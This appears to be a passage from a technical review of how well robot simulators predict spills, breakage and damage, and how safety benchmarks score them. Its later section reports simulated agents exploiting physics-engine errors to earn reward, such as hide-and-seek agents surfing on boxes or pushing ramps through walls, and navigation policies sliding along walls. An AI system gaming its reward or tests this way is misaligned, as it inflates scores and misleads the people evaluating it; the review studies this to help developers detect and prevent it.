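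*To Stir or Not to Stir* (Lopez-Guevara, Pucci and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, replaced the messy calibration pours with stirring. The robot moved a loosely held stick through the liquid and adjusted the simulator until the simulated stick leaned as much as the real one. After ten rounds of fitting to stirring, pours planned in simulation spilled an average of less than 5% of the water over five repetitions, under half the spill after ten rounds of fitting to pours. These results show that the planned pours were good, but the simulator could still be wrong about how much a bad pour spills.

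Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions in *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*. They simulated 6,805 pours in FleX and had a real arm carry out 50 of them with a cell culture flask. The root-mean-square error in the predicted volume was 10.8 millilitres, the average error was 21%, and the largest error was 49.3 millilitres. For a larger bottle, the root-mean-square error was 29.2 millilitres and the average error was 52%. They don't identify the cause of the larger error, but the lack of air in the simulation is one possibility for a container with a narrow neck.

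The simulator predicted spills less accurately than volumes. It overestimated the spill in 35 of the 50 flask pours, by 2.1 millilitres on average and 13.2 at most, and underestimated it in the other 15, by 0.5 on average and 2.4 at most. Over all 50 pours, its predictions were about 1.3 millilitres too high on average, while the real spill averaged less than 1 millilitre. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but the average prediction was more than twice the real spill, which makes it a poor basis for a spill rate.

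Darvish and colleagues found closer agreement on volume. In ten real trials, their robot poured an average of 59.6 millilitres from a beaker holding 102, compared with 61.3 out of 100 in simulation. But the real volumes varied more, with a spread of 7.9 millilitres against 4.4, and a simulator that gets the average right can still badly underestimate spills. If these spreads are standard deviations and the volumes follow a bell curve, a 75-millilitre receiving beaker would overflow about once in 40 real pours but less than once in 1,000 simulated ones.

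*FORM* (Tretiakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fitted its model to the particular liquid and cup in use, estimating glycerol's viscosity and a coefficient for its contact with the cup from a single robot pour. It then used the material point method to choose tilt angles for six target volumes from 60 to 160 millilitres, and the robot made five real pours for each. The average volume was within 3.8 millilitres of every target, although individual pours can miss by more.

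The fitted viscosity was 3.44 pascal-seconds, while the viscosity of pure glycerol at 20 degrees Celsius is about 1.4. Tretiakov and colleagues call their value "effective", and it probably compensates for something their simplified flow model leaves out. Glycerol that thick flows slowly and hardly splashes, so these results may not apply to coffee.

Volume is relatively easy to predict because geometry does much of the work. A round mug of depth H, tilted by an angle θ, can hold at most

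V = π·R²·(H − R·tan θ)

as long as the liquid still covers the base. At 45 degrees, a mug 8 centimetres wide and 9 deep holds 251 millilitres. If it started with 300, about 49 will pour out however runny the liquid is, given enough time. When the robot tilts the mug back early, the flow rate matters too. This may help explain why Schober and colleagues' largest errors occurred when the target was 30% to 70% of the starting volume.

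Another way to reduce the error is to correct the simulation during the pour. *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation* (Schenck and Fox, 2017) tracked heated water with a thermal camera and compared it with the simulated liquid, according to *Adaptable Pouring* by López Guevara and colleagues. This method can't be used in a test that runs entirely in simulation, because there is no real liquid to compare with.

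### Overflows, splashes, dribbles and puddles

A large overfill is the easiest spill to predict, because it depends mainly on how much the cup holds. *ESI-Bench* (2026) measures each container's capacity by dipping it into simulated water and counting the particles that stay inside. It then moves the particles to another container and records whether they all fit. A tester can use the dipping method to check a simulated mug against the real one. If particles stop 1 millimetre short of the wall, a mug 8 centimetres wide loses 5% of its capacity. Surface tension also lets real coffee bulge slightly above the rim. Simulation can therefore detect an overfill of 50 millilitres but can't reliably detect one of 5 millilitres.

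Splashes are much harder to simulate. Coffee that falls 10 centimetres lands at 1.4 metres a second and can throw off droplets a millimetre across. One 5-millimetre particle contains as much liquid as 240 such droplets, so a simulation with particles that size shows a splash as a few large blobs or not at all. None of these pouring studies measured splashes separately. López Guevara and colleagues weighed everything that landed outside the cup, which included both splashes and water that missed.

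There is direct evidence that a simulator can fail to reproduce liquid dribbling down the outside of a container. In the stirring study, pours of glycerin and gel spilled much more than pours of water. Lopez-Guevara and colleagues traced the extra glycerin spill to the liquid sticking to the pouring cup, which their simulator couldn't reproduce. More calibration reduced the spill but couldn't make the simulator model the sticking. Water and coffee cling less strongly, but a slow pour can still run down the side of a mug.

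The area that a spill covers depends on surface tension, wetting and the texture of the table. If 20 millilitres of coffee form a puddle 2 millimetres deep, the puddle covers 100 square centimetres and reaches 5.6 centimetres from its centre. The same coffee simulated as a single layer of 5-millimetre particles covers 40 square centimetres and reaches 3.6 centimetres, so a phone 5 centimetres from the centre would stay dry in the simulation. If the particles attract each other too weakly, they may roll apart and wet too much of the table.

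This error affects any score based on which objects get wet, such as the one in *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), which counts the liquid particles touching each part of an object. None of the pouring studies recorded where the spilled liquid went after it landed.

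## Breakage and irreversible damage

A standard physics engine can't break a mug, because it fixes the number, shapes and masses of the rigid bodies when the scene loads. Breaking the mug would mean replacing one body with several new ones, and the engine has no rule for when to do that or what shapes to give them.

The simulator also keeps no record of past loads. A simulated mug that has just landed hard is in the same state as one that the robot set down gently in the same place, so the hard landing doesn't make it more likely to break in its next fall. A real mug may have a hairline crack after a hard landing and break under a load it would previously have survived.

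PhysX users can build an object from several bodies and connect them with joints that break above a set force, but they have to choose the pieces and the force themselves. *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026) points out that the physics part of OpenUSD, a common file format for simulated scenes, covers rigid bodies, joints and friction but not fracture. Users therefore have to set up breakage again in each engine.

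### Stress, energy and cracks

The simplest test for breakage compares the stress at each point with the material's strength, the stress at which samples of it fail. Ceramic and glass usually fail in tension, when a load pulls them apart. The test works for smooth objects, but elastic theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a sharp crack. The test therefore predicts that a cracked plate will break under any load, although real cracked plates can withstand small loads.

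In 1921 the engineer A. A. Griffith proposed a test based on energy. A growing crack relaxes the material around it, which releases elastic energy, but creating new surface uses energy up. The crack grows only if the release covers the cost. For a crack of length 2a in a wide plate under tension, this happens at a stress of

σ = √(E·Γ/(π·a))

where E is Young's modulus and Γ is the fracture energy, the cost per square metre of crack. For ceramic jars, Hollis and colleagues assume a modulus of 6 gigapascals, a fracture energy of 14 joules per square metre and a strength of 6 megapascals. In Griffith's formula, these values correspond to a crack about 1.5 millimetres long. A crack four times as long would halve the strength.

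Cohesive interfaces combine both tests. The modeller places a potential crack between neighbouring finite elements, and it stays closed until the stress across it reaches the strength. As the crack opens, the stress falls to zero, and the work of opening it equals the fracture energy. If the stress falls linearly as the gap widens, an interface with the jar's values separates completely at a gap of about 5 micrometres. The damage is permanent, so the object's later behaviour depends on the loads it has already carried.

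In this method, cracks can follow only the edges of elements, and the elements have to be much smaller than the softening zone at the crack's tip, which is roughly E·Γ/σ² long, or 2.3 millimetres for the jar. *Breaking Bad* (Sellán, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a single detailed fracture simulation often takes days or weeks.

### Cracks prepared in advance

Games and films often use a method that needs less computation. A program cuts the object into pieces before the simulation starts, holds them together, and releases some of them when a contact is strong enough. Programs commonly make the cuts by scattering points through the object and assigning each part of the material to its nearest point. This produces only convex pieces, which look artificially regular. Epic Games' *Chaos EDamageEvaluationModel* lists two ways to decide when pieces separate in Unreal Engine. Users can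 enter damage thresholds directly, which can be unrealistic according to the page, or let the engine calculate them from the material's strength and the area that connects the pieces.

Sellán and colleagues use more physics to choose the cuts. Every solid has patterns of deformation that take little energy, such as a ruler bending. They compute similar patterns but let mesh elements separate, with a penalty for each gap. The patterns with the lowest combined energy and penalty, called fracture modes, show where the shape splits most naturally. To simulate a blow, the program expresses it as a mixture of 20 modes and breaks the object wherever the resulting gap exceeds a threshold, which takes about a millisecond.

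The team generated more than a million broken objects with this method to train programs that reassemble fragments. They drew the threshold at random to represent materials of different fragility. They discarded every result with fewer than two pieces, so the collection can't show how often a blow leaves a mug whole.

#### Torn parchment and shattered jars

Hollis and colleagues demonstrated both approaches in robot scenes. In one scene, two simulated robot hands tore parchment from a roll and laid it over a bowl. The parchment was a thin finite-element sheet with cohesive interfaces along its inner edges. The path of the tear emerged as 49 interfaces failed one after another, rather than being prescribed. The detached sheet covered 95% of the bowl's opening.

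Each jar's scanned surface is divided into patches, and its wall is assumed to be 4.5 millimetres thick. Bonds in NVIDIA Blast, a fracture library, join neighbouring patches. A bond breaks permanently once the stress in the wall exceeds 6 megapascals, and PhysX then simulates the fragments as ordinary rigid bodies. Cracks can run only along the borders between patches.

Every jar has the same assumed strength, stiffness, fracture energy and density (1,850 kilograms per cubic metre), because a scan can't measure any of them. Errors in the assumed strength have a large effect on drop tests. If the contact acts like an undamped spring, the peak stress is proportional to the impact speed, which grows with the square root of the height. A real jar twice as strong as the simulated one would then survive a fall from four times the height. Hollis and colleagues leave validation of the parchment against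 measured breaking forces to future work.

This uncertainty remains even when a simulation reproduces a video of a breaking object. The same system rebuilt three computer-generated videos as simulations, including one of a watermelon breaking apart on impact. With the system's tools, the AI model Gemini 4 Argon produced simulations that overlapped the original motion by 99% on average, up from under 1% without them. But Hollis and colleagues caution that other parameter values might fit equally well, and they haven't tested the fitted ones on other interactions. A simulated watermelon that splits correctly in one fall may therefore also split in a much gentler fall that would leave a real one intact.

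### Real fractures are rougher

Lamb, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Breaks*, scanned 150 broken household objects, mostly ceramic, along with an intact counterpart of each. They compared the fracture surfaces with those in *Breaking Bad* and in a computer-generated collection of objects cut with simple shapes. To measure roughness, they sorted the directions each surface faces into bins and calculated the share of bins filled, which is close to zero for a flat cut because it faces only one way.

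| Source of the fractures | Coarse roughness (42 bins) | Fine roughness (642 bins) |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.747 | 0.525 |
| Fracture modes (*Breaking Bad*) | 0.367 | 0.066 |
| Cuts with simple shapes | 0.569 | 0.204 |

Some of the difference in fine roughness comes from resolution. The real scans average over a million triangles, and the *Breaking Bad* objects about 18,000. A surface with few triangles can't fill 642 bins. The coarse measure is less sensitive to resolution and still shows a clear gap. The real broken objects were also less convex.

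Simulated shards may not reliably show where the sharp edges will be when a robot has to clear up a broken plate. Real objects also don't always split into a few large parts. When Lamb and colleagues hit a mug with a mallet, its handle shattered into bits too small to reassemble. They labelled each object with its material and how they damaged it, but not the force they used, so their dataset can't supply breaking thresholds. They broke most of the objects with a mallet and only 26 by dropping them.

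### Why identical mugs break at different loads

Even a perfect fracture simulation couldn't predict whether a particular mug will break, because nobody knows the mug's flaws. Ceramic contains pores and tiny cracks from firing, and washing and stacking add scratches. A mug's strength depends, by Griffith's formula, on the worst flaw in a highly stressed place, and that flaw differs between mugs from the same box.

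Engineers describe the scatter with a Weibull distribution. If a load F₅₀ breaks half of all mugs, the share that a load F breaks is

P = 1 − 0.5^((F/F₅₀)^m)

where a higher m means less scatter. Typical textbook values are about 5 for pottery and 10 for engineering ceramics. The table assumes that half of the mugs break at 100 newtons.

| Share of mugs that break | Load if m = 5 | Load if m = 10 |
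|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 N | 65 N |
| 10% | 69 N | 83 N |
| 50% | 100 N | 100 N |
| 90% | 127 N | 113 N |

A damage model with a fixed threshold of 100 newtons predicts no breakage at 80 newtons, but about 20% of the mugs would break at that load if m is 5, and about 7% if m is 10. If a policy causes many moderate impacts and few severe ones, most of its real breakages could come from impacts below the threshold.

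### A health score instead of a crack

Safety benchmarks usually leave the object whole and keep a score. DamageSim, the damage model in OopsieVerse by Balaji and colleagues, works this way in two simulators, OmniGibson and the MuJoCo-based RoboCasa. Every part of an object starts with a health of 100. At each physics step, DamageSim takes the contact forces on the part and splits each into a component along the part's acceleration and a component across it. It adds up the sizes of the components, giving F∥ and F⊥, and computes

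load = α·F∥ + β·F⊥

damage = Λ·max(load − threshold, 0)

The component along the acceleration is meant to capture impacts, and the component perpendicular to it is meant to capture steady squeezing. The damage at each step is subtracted from the part's health, and the object's health equals that of its least healthy part. Losing health doesn't change the object's physics, so a wine glass with no health left still stands on the table and holds its wine.

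The user sets the weights, threshold and rate Λ. Balaji and colleagues list the values they chose without giving units, but they seem to mean newtons.

| Object | α | β | Threshold | Rate Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 |

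Balaji and colleagues set these numbers by hand, as a proxy for unsafe handling, and didn't fit them to measured breaking loads. A beer bottle and a wine glass have identical values, although the bottle is much sturdier. For new objects, they advise starting with the values of a similar object in the list and adjusting them slightly.

The split by direction can also give the wrong result for a steady grip. Suppose two fingers each press with 10 newtons on a wine glass that weighs 1.5 newtons. While the arm accelerates gently upwards, the grip forces are perpendicular to the acceleration and count at half their value, so the load is about 11.5 and the glass is unharmed. If the arm instead accelerates along the line between the fingers, however gently, the grip forces count in full. The load rises to about 20.8, and the published formula reduces the glass's health from 100 to zero in a single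 step.

Heat and wetting follow the same pattern, but only in OmniGibson, because RoboCasa simulates neither. A laptop loses health while its temperature is above 50 or below −20 degrees, and the robot loses health above 40. Since OmniGibson gives each object a single temperature, the score can't represent a cold glass that cracks because boiling water heats only its inside. The wetting score uses the particle count from the previous section. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional one. Depending on the particle size, 20 particles could be 2.5 millilitres of coffee or less than 0.2 millilitres.

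### Completed tasks and safe ones

Balaji and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GR00T, a policy that takes camera images and written instructions, on eight tasks without further training. A run counted as safe only if it completed the task and DamageSim registered no damage.

| Task | Simulator | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | OmniGibson | 92% | 4% |
| Ignite wood | OmniGibson | 60% | 0% |
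| Pick up scrubber | OmniGibson | 28% | 8% |
| Attach camera | OmniGibson | 8% | 4% |
| Open single door | RoboCasa | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on microwave | RoboCasa | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on stove | RoboCasa | 88% | 8% |
| Move item from counter to microwave | RoboCasa | 20% | 20% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs per task better than the 30 that Balaji and colleagues report. If there were 25 runs, GR00T opened the microwave in 23 of them, but safely in only one. The other 22 would not necessarily have broken the microwave, because in tasks with doors DamageSim also tracks the robot, and any load on the arm above its threshold makes a run unsafe.

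The last row shows a different weakness of the safe completion rate, which treats a failed run that does severe damage the same as one in which the robot never moves. All the completed runs were safe, but average health was only 29 out of 100, so the failed runs must have done a lot of damage.

The score can also guide training. A policy rewarded only for getting a plate to the target learned to drop it, and almost none of its runs were safe. With a penalty for damage, more than 80% were safe. Because the training reward and the test used the same score, this result is only weak evidence of how safely the policy would handle real plates.

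A test on a real Franka arm, which compared two policies, is better evidence. One policy learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health score. The other learned from a larger set, from which the team had removed every episode where any object's health fell below 95. Each policy tried ten times to put a cereal box on a shelf and ten times to pour water near a laptop.

| Policy | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
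|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the score | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Trained on filtered episodes | 75% | 65% | 15% |

That is 15 unsafe attempts against 3. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The set of demonstrations was also larger and different, which may explain part of the improvement, but the score clearly helped select safer demonstrations.

Balaji and colleagues conclude that their approximations represent real damage sources faithfully enough, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. People watched for toppled objects and spilled water, which both involve motion, and nobody measured a force or the load at which an object breaks. A much cruder score that penalised any contact with fragile objects might have selected similar demonstrations.

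### The same landing at three timesteps

DamageSim adds damage at every physics step, but neither its published formulas nor its parameter tables include the step length. Unless the code corrects for this, the score depends on the step length.

With hard contact, a shorter step raises the peak force. An impact that delivers an impulse J in one step removes Λ·(J/Δt − threshold) points. For a load that lasts many steps, a shorter step leaves the force unchanged but subtracts points more times per second. The table applies the coffee cup's values to the 0.3-kilogram mug landing at 1 metre a second, and the default values to an object under a steady load 10 newtons above the threshold.

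| Timestep | Damage to the mug from landing | Time until the squeezed object has no health |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 0 | 0.4 s |
| 2 ms | 0 | 0.2 s |
| 1 ms | 150 (destroyed) | 0.1 s |

Multiplying each step's damage by the timestep, and rescaling Λ to match, would mostly fix this. A steady squeeze would remove the same number of points per second at any step length, and the damage from a hard impact would approach Λ·J as the steps get shorter, instead of growing without limit. But the threshold would become meaningless for hard impacts, because even a light tap exceeds it when the steps are short enough.

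No such correction helps with the softness of the contact. With hard contact and 1-millisecond steps, the mug begins to lose health after falling 1.3 centimetres. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, it survives falls of up to 1.3 metres. Balaji and colleagues list one set of values per object for both simulators, so the same health score can result from very different handling in each simulator.

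### Thresholds from material tests

*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) sets its damage thresholds more carefully. It collects published material properties for 91 objects. After a simulated run, its program builds a finite-element model of the object for each recorded grasp, with the fingers in the same places, and raises the load until the model meets a damage criterion. If the recorded grip force was higher than that load, the object counts as damaged. The calculation uses grip forces, which rigid-body engines compute more reliably than impact forces.

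In laboratory tests that weren't used to fit the model, half-eggshells broke at about 35 to 50 newtons, depending on where the load was applied. The model's predictions were 8% to 21% too high, which is good agreement for a natural material.

A load far below the breaking load can crack an egg. In the model, a crack starts on the inside of the shell, under the finger, at a median of about 5 newtons. Park and colleagues use this crack as their criterion for damage, because US grading rules exclude even eggs with hairline cracks from the grades for sale. The hardest grip they recorded on a walnut in a successful run was 16 newtons per finger. An egg under that grip would count as damaged by this criterion, though it probably wouldn't collapse, so a tester who counted only collapsed eggs as damaged would score the same runs much higher.

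Ten policies attempted the tasks on SimplerEnv, a benchmark built on simulated copies of real robot set-ups, with 12 runs per policy and object.

| Object | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Yakult bottle | 70.0% | 68.3% |

Across the six more delicate objects, the policies completed the task in 48.3% of runs, but in only 13.5% without damage. This is probably because they mostly open or close the gripper fully, whatever they are holding, as they learned to do from their training data. When Park and colleagues retrained one policy with grip labels suited to each object, the share of runs it completed without damage on these objects rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, but its overall completion rate fell from 70.8% to 38.9%.

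Park and colleagues criticise OopsieVerse for setting its criteria by hand and ignoring where the robot grips an object. Their own method is better grounded for grasps, but it doesn't cover drops or other impacts, and it gives each grasp a single threshold although real specimens vary. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the method's damage predictions with a real robot.

### Comparing policies and predicting breakage

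Like the simulated stresses in tofu, a damage score is more useful for telling which of two policies is rougher than for predicting whether an object will break. But health is less robust than force for comparing policies, because it has a minimum and a maximum. In DamageSim, a wine glass has full health at a load of 15 and loses all of it in a single step at a load of 16. Policies that hit the glass with 20 and 200 newtons therefore get the same score, as do any two policies that stay below 15.

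A tester who wants to rank policies should save the raw loads and check whether the ranking holds at several damage thresholds. The results of Park and colleagues hold up under a similar check. For the most delicate object of each type, the median force in damaged runs was two to six times the threshold, so doubling every threshold would reclassify at most about half of those runs as undamaged.

Predicting breakage requires breaking real objects. A tester could drop mugs onto the actual shelf at several speeds and in several orientations, and record the share that break. The simulator would then provide the impact speed and the part of the mug that lands first, and the measured shares would give the probability of breakage, so the prediction would not depend on the simulated peak force. The test needs many mugs, because even if all 20 mugs dropped at a given speed survive, the true breakage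 rate at that speed could still be as high as 14%.

### Damage to the robot

Robots can also damage themselves, and contact force is a poor measure of that damage. For the robot, DamageSim weights forces along the acceleration by 0.01, so a blow of 5,000 newtons in that direction would not reduce its health. The score also doesn't account for how far from a joint the force acts. A push of 100 newtons on a gripper 80 centimetres from the shoulder can put a torque of 80 newton-metres on the shoulder's gears, while the same push 10 centimetres from the shoulder produces at most 10.

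Physics engines already compute joint loads, so a tester can compare them with the peak torque the gearbox's manufacturer allows. This comparison is reasonable for slow pushes, such as a robot forcing a stuck door. It is less reliable in a hard collision, because the error in the contact force carries over to the joint load and a model with rigid joints leaves out the flexing of the gears.

Measuring wear requires recording ordinary loads as well as excessive ones. The life of a ball bearing falls roughly with the cube of its load, so a policy that doubles the load wears out the bearing about eight times as fast, even if it never exceeds a limit. DamageSim counts no damage from loads below its threshold. *HolidayFactory 1.0* simulates motor heat and friction inside the joints and doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so it can show a robot slowly overheating over a shift. Unlike hot motors,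 worn gears don't recover with rest, so a test for wear would also have to add up the load cycles on each joint.

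## Policies that exploit simulator errors

The policy did not cause the false contact that threw RoboTwin's can out of its basket. But if a policy trains in a faulty simulator and the fault sometimes earns a reward, the policy learns to trigger the fault more often.

When a policy learns to exploit a simulator error, its success rate in simulation rises, so the problem does not show up in the score. Errors that occur by chance usually lower the success rate, because random shoves rarely help with a task.

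### Why training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning tries huge numbers of actions and raises the probability of those that earn more reward than expected. Suppose one action in a million sets off an overlap that throws an object towards its goal. A test of 1,000 trials with 200 actions each will probably contain no such event, but training with 4,000 simulated robots that each take 50 actions a second will contain about 720 per simulated hour. Each event makes the action a little more likely, until the policy produces it regularly.

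A policy could exploit many of the errors described in earlier sections. If it presses an object into a wall, the engine may push the object back out with energy that no motor supplied. If the engine allows too much friction along the diagonal, the policy could turn its gripper 45 degrees to get a stronger grip. A foot that vibrates against the floor may get a small push from the overlap correction at each touch, letting the robot slide along without stepping.

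As early as 2010, Koos and colleagues suggested that the best solutions found in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models badly, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021). *Factory* (2022), which introduced fast simulation of nuts, bolts and other tight-fitting parts, calls the exploitation of simulator errors a common experience among simulator developers. It therefore treats successful training as evidence that its simulator is robust. That evidence is weak unless researchers also inspect the learned behaviour, because a policy that exploits an error also trains successfully.

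### Surfing boxes and vanishing ramps

The best-known case is a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents that could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. Hiders earned a reward while no seeker could see them, and seekers earned the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders in turn learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area.

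After 380 million games, the seekers unexpectedly learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker could move the box it stood on by gripping it. A real robot would need something outside the box to push against.

OpenAI's account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiders found an error in the contact physics. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub adds that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a suitably angled ramp.

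These tricks are obvious to anyone who watches the games, but they can be easy to miss in summary statistics. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes moved, and box surfing raised that figure only slightly.

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 such stories from across machine learning. In one, Batra and colleagues searched for as many different walking styles as possible for a simulated humanoid. They removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low, and the humanoid immediately fell over and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. The researchers had assumed that each foot must touch the ground part of the time, but the measured share was close to zero. A humanoid may be able to move like this, so the result isn't necessarily a physics engine error. The simulation lacked the rule against it and any penalty for scraping a real robot's hips along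 the floor.

### A robot that slid along walls

The best-measured robot case is about navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine policies in a real laboratory room and in a copy of it in the simulator Habitat. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop.

The scoring increased the incentive to slide. It rewarded short paths and measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a robot that slid around a corner was scored as if it had cut through the wall. Some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route.

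Three of the nine policies were trained with sliding enabled. The table compares their average score with that of the other six. Scores combine success with path length and range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the simulator overestimated the performance of both groups of policies, but by twice as much for those trained with sliding (0.16 against 0.08). With sliding off, it slightly underestimated both. The difference between the groups isn't due to sliding alone, because they also trained with different amounts of noise in the robot's movements.

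Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. Their averages don't show this, since the three policies trained with sliding did slightly better in the real room than the other six. In this room, the fault did more to distort the evaluation in simulation than to harm the policies' real performance. Across all nine policies, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with the original settings, because nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation.

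### A walking robot that never fell in simulation

Policies can exploit a simulator's errors even when its engine has no bug. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that learn from recordings to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The paper's rebuilt versions of these simulators accurately predicted recordings they hadn't trained on. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation.

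None of the 10,000 recorded rows used to train the networks contained a fall. The failed policies' states and commands also lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from this training data than those of a working policy. A validation study like those described earlier would have passed these simulators, because it tests recorded motions, whereas policy training leads to whatever motions score highly.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

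A policy's simulated score can be too high even if no policy has found a dramatic way to exploit the simulator. Suppose 100 policies each succeed in 70% of real attempts, and the simulator misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The simulated scores still average about 70%. But the policy with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 points. That policy would therefore appear to succeed in about 80% of attempts.

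| Equally good policies compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 15 points |

If the policies' true success rates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. About half of it is real when those rates vary as much as the errors do.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They imagine drawing n simulators at random, each with its own masses, friction coefficients and so on. Let J(θ) be the expected score of policy θ over all possible draws and Ĵ(θ) its average over the n draws used in training. The bias is

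b = E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where E is the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and each maximum is over all policies.

The highest simulated score is at least as high as the simulated score of the truly best policy, which on average equals that policy's true score because the errors cancel out. The highest simulated score therefore exceeds the best policy's true score by an average of b, which is zero or more. The policy with the highest simulated score is often not the truly best one, so the average gap between its simulated and true scores is b plus the average amount by which its true score falls short of the best.

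This result assumes that the simulators are right on average, which is optimistic for contact physics. If every sampled simulator gives too much grip on the diagonal, J is too high for policies that use the diagonal, and that error adds to b.

Running the winning policy again in the same simulator removes the luck of the particular trials but not the bias, because a simulator that gives a policy too high a score will do so again. The bias also affects simulator tuning. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and kept the one that agreed best with the real robot, which raised the correlation for success rates from 0.18 to 0.84. The improvement is too large to be only luck, but the correlation would probably be somewhat lower than 0.84 for a new set of policies.

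### Which policies are exposed

A policy can exploit only simulator errors that influenced its training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) explains that imitation learning measures how far a policy's actions are from the expert's. If the demonstrations come from a real robot, simulated outcomes don't affect training, so the policy can't learn that pressing a mug into a wall makes the mug fly in the simulator. It can still encounter simulator errors during a test, but only by chance.

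Developers can reintroduce the bias by saving ten versions of such a policy and keeping the one with the highest simulated score. If simulated scores have errors of 4 points, the highest score among ten equally good versions will be about 6 points too high.

Imitating simulated demonstrations carries an intermediate risk, because the policy copies any simulator errors the demonstrator exploited. For four tasks, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied the simulated training data and tested the resulting policies on a real robot. In the basic setting, the policies succeeded in 54 of 100 real attempts with the default data, 47 with extreme physics settings and 21 with low visual quality. The difference between 54 and 47 could be due to chance. For simple tasks such as pressing a bell or stacking bowls, unrealistic images reduced success more than unrealistic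 physics did.

A policy has the most opportunity to exploit a simulator's errors when it is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning in the same simulator used to test it. Developers increasingly do this with robot foundation models, which learn general skills from large collections of robot data. *π_RL* (2025) fine-tuned one such model, π0, in the SIMPLER benchmark and raised its average success rate there from 67.2% to 86.7%. The gain may be mostly real skill, but the score doesn't show how much of it is adaptation to that particular simulator.

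Such fine-tuning has rarely been tested on real robots, but the results are fairly encouraging. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a model closed a real drawer in 8 of 10 attempts both before and after reinforcement learning in simulation, though ten attempts are too few to detect anything but a huge change in the success rate. After the training, it pushed more directly and no longer copied the hesitations of human operators. *VLaRL* (2026) kept the foundation model fixed and used simulation to train a second policy that corrects its actions. Real-world success rates rose on all four contact-heavy tasks with both models tested, so fine-tuning in simulation can clearly teach skills that work outside it.

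Simulator errors can also mislead safety testers who use reinforcement learning to look for accidents. These testers reward an agent for steering the robot into danger. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a case study with a mobile robot, warns that bugs and simplifications in the simulator can lead such an agent to unintended behaviour. This can make the robot look more dangerous than it is, because the worst accident found may be one that only the simulator can produce. Before reporting such an accident, a tester should reproduce it in another engine or, if that is safe, on hardware.

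### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is the most common defence, because an exploit that depends on one simulator setting stops earning reward when that setting varies. Muratore and colleagues tested it on two real devices, a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed in all but 2 trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomized masses, friction and delays mostly worked.

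The team also built a rule for when to stop training. They train rival policies on fresh draws, compare the candidate with them, and continue training until the candidate probably loses no more than a chosen amount. For simpler cases, *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the loss on the real system grows more slowly than the length of the task, provided the set of simulators is finite or meets certain smoothness conditions.

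Averaging over randomized simulators does not remove an error that they all share. In the example with 100 policies, averaging over 16 simulators with independent errors would cut the winner's overestimate from 10 points to 2.5. If half of the variance comes from an error common to all 16, the overestimate falls only to about 7 points, and adding more simulators hardly reduces it further. Contact errors are often shared, because changing the mug's mass and friction does not change the engine's contact code. Baker and colleagues randomized the rooms, walls and boxes in every game, and the agents still surfed on boxes. With less randomization, the agents reached fewer stages of the contest.

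### A second engine

Testing the finished policy in another engine can expose errors that the first engine makes in every random draw of its parameters. When Muratore and colleagues moved policies between the engines Vortex and Bullet in 2018, they saw notable differences even with purely rigid bodies.

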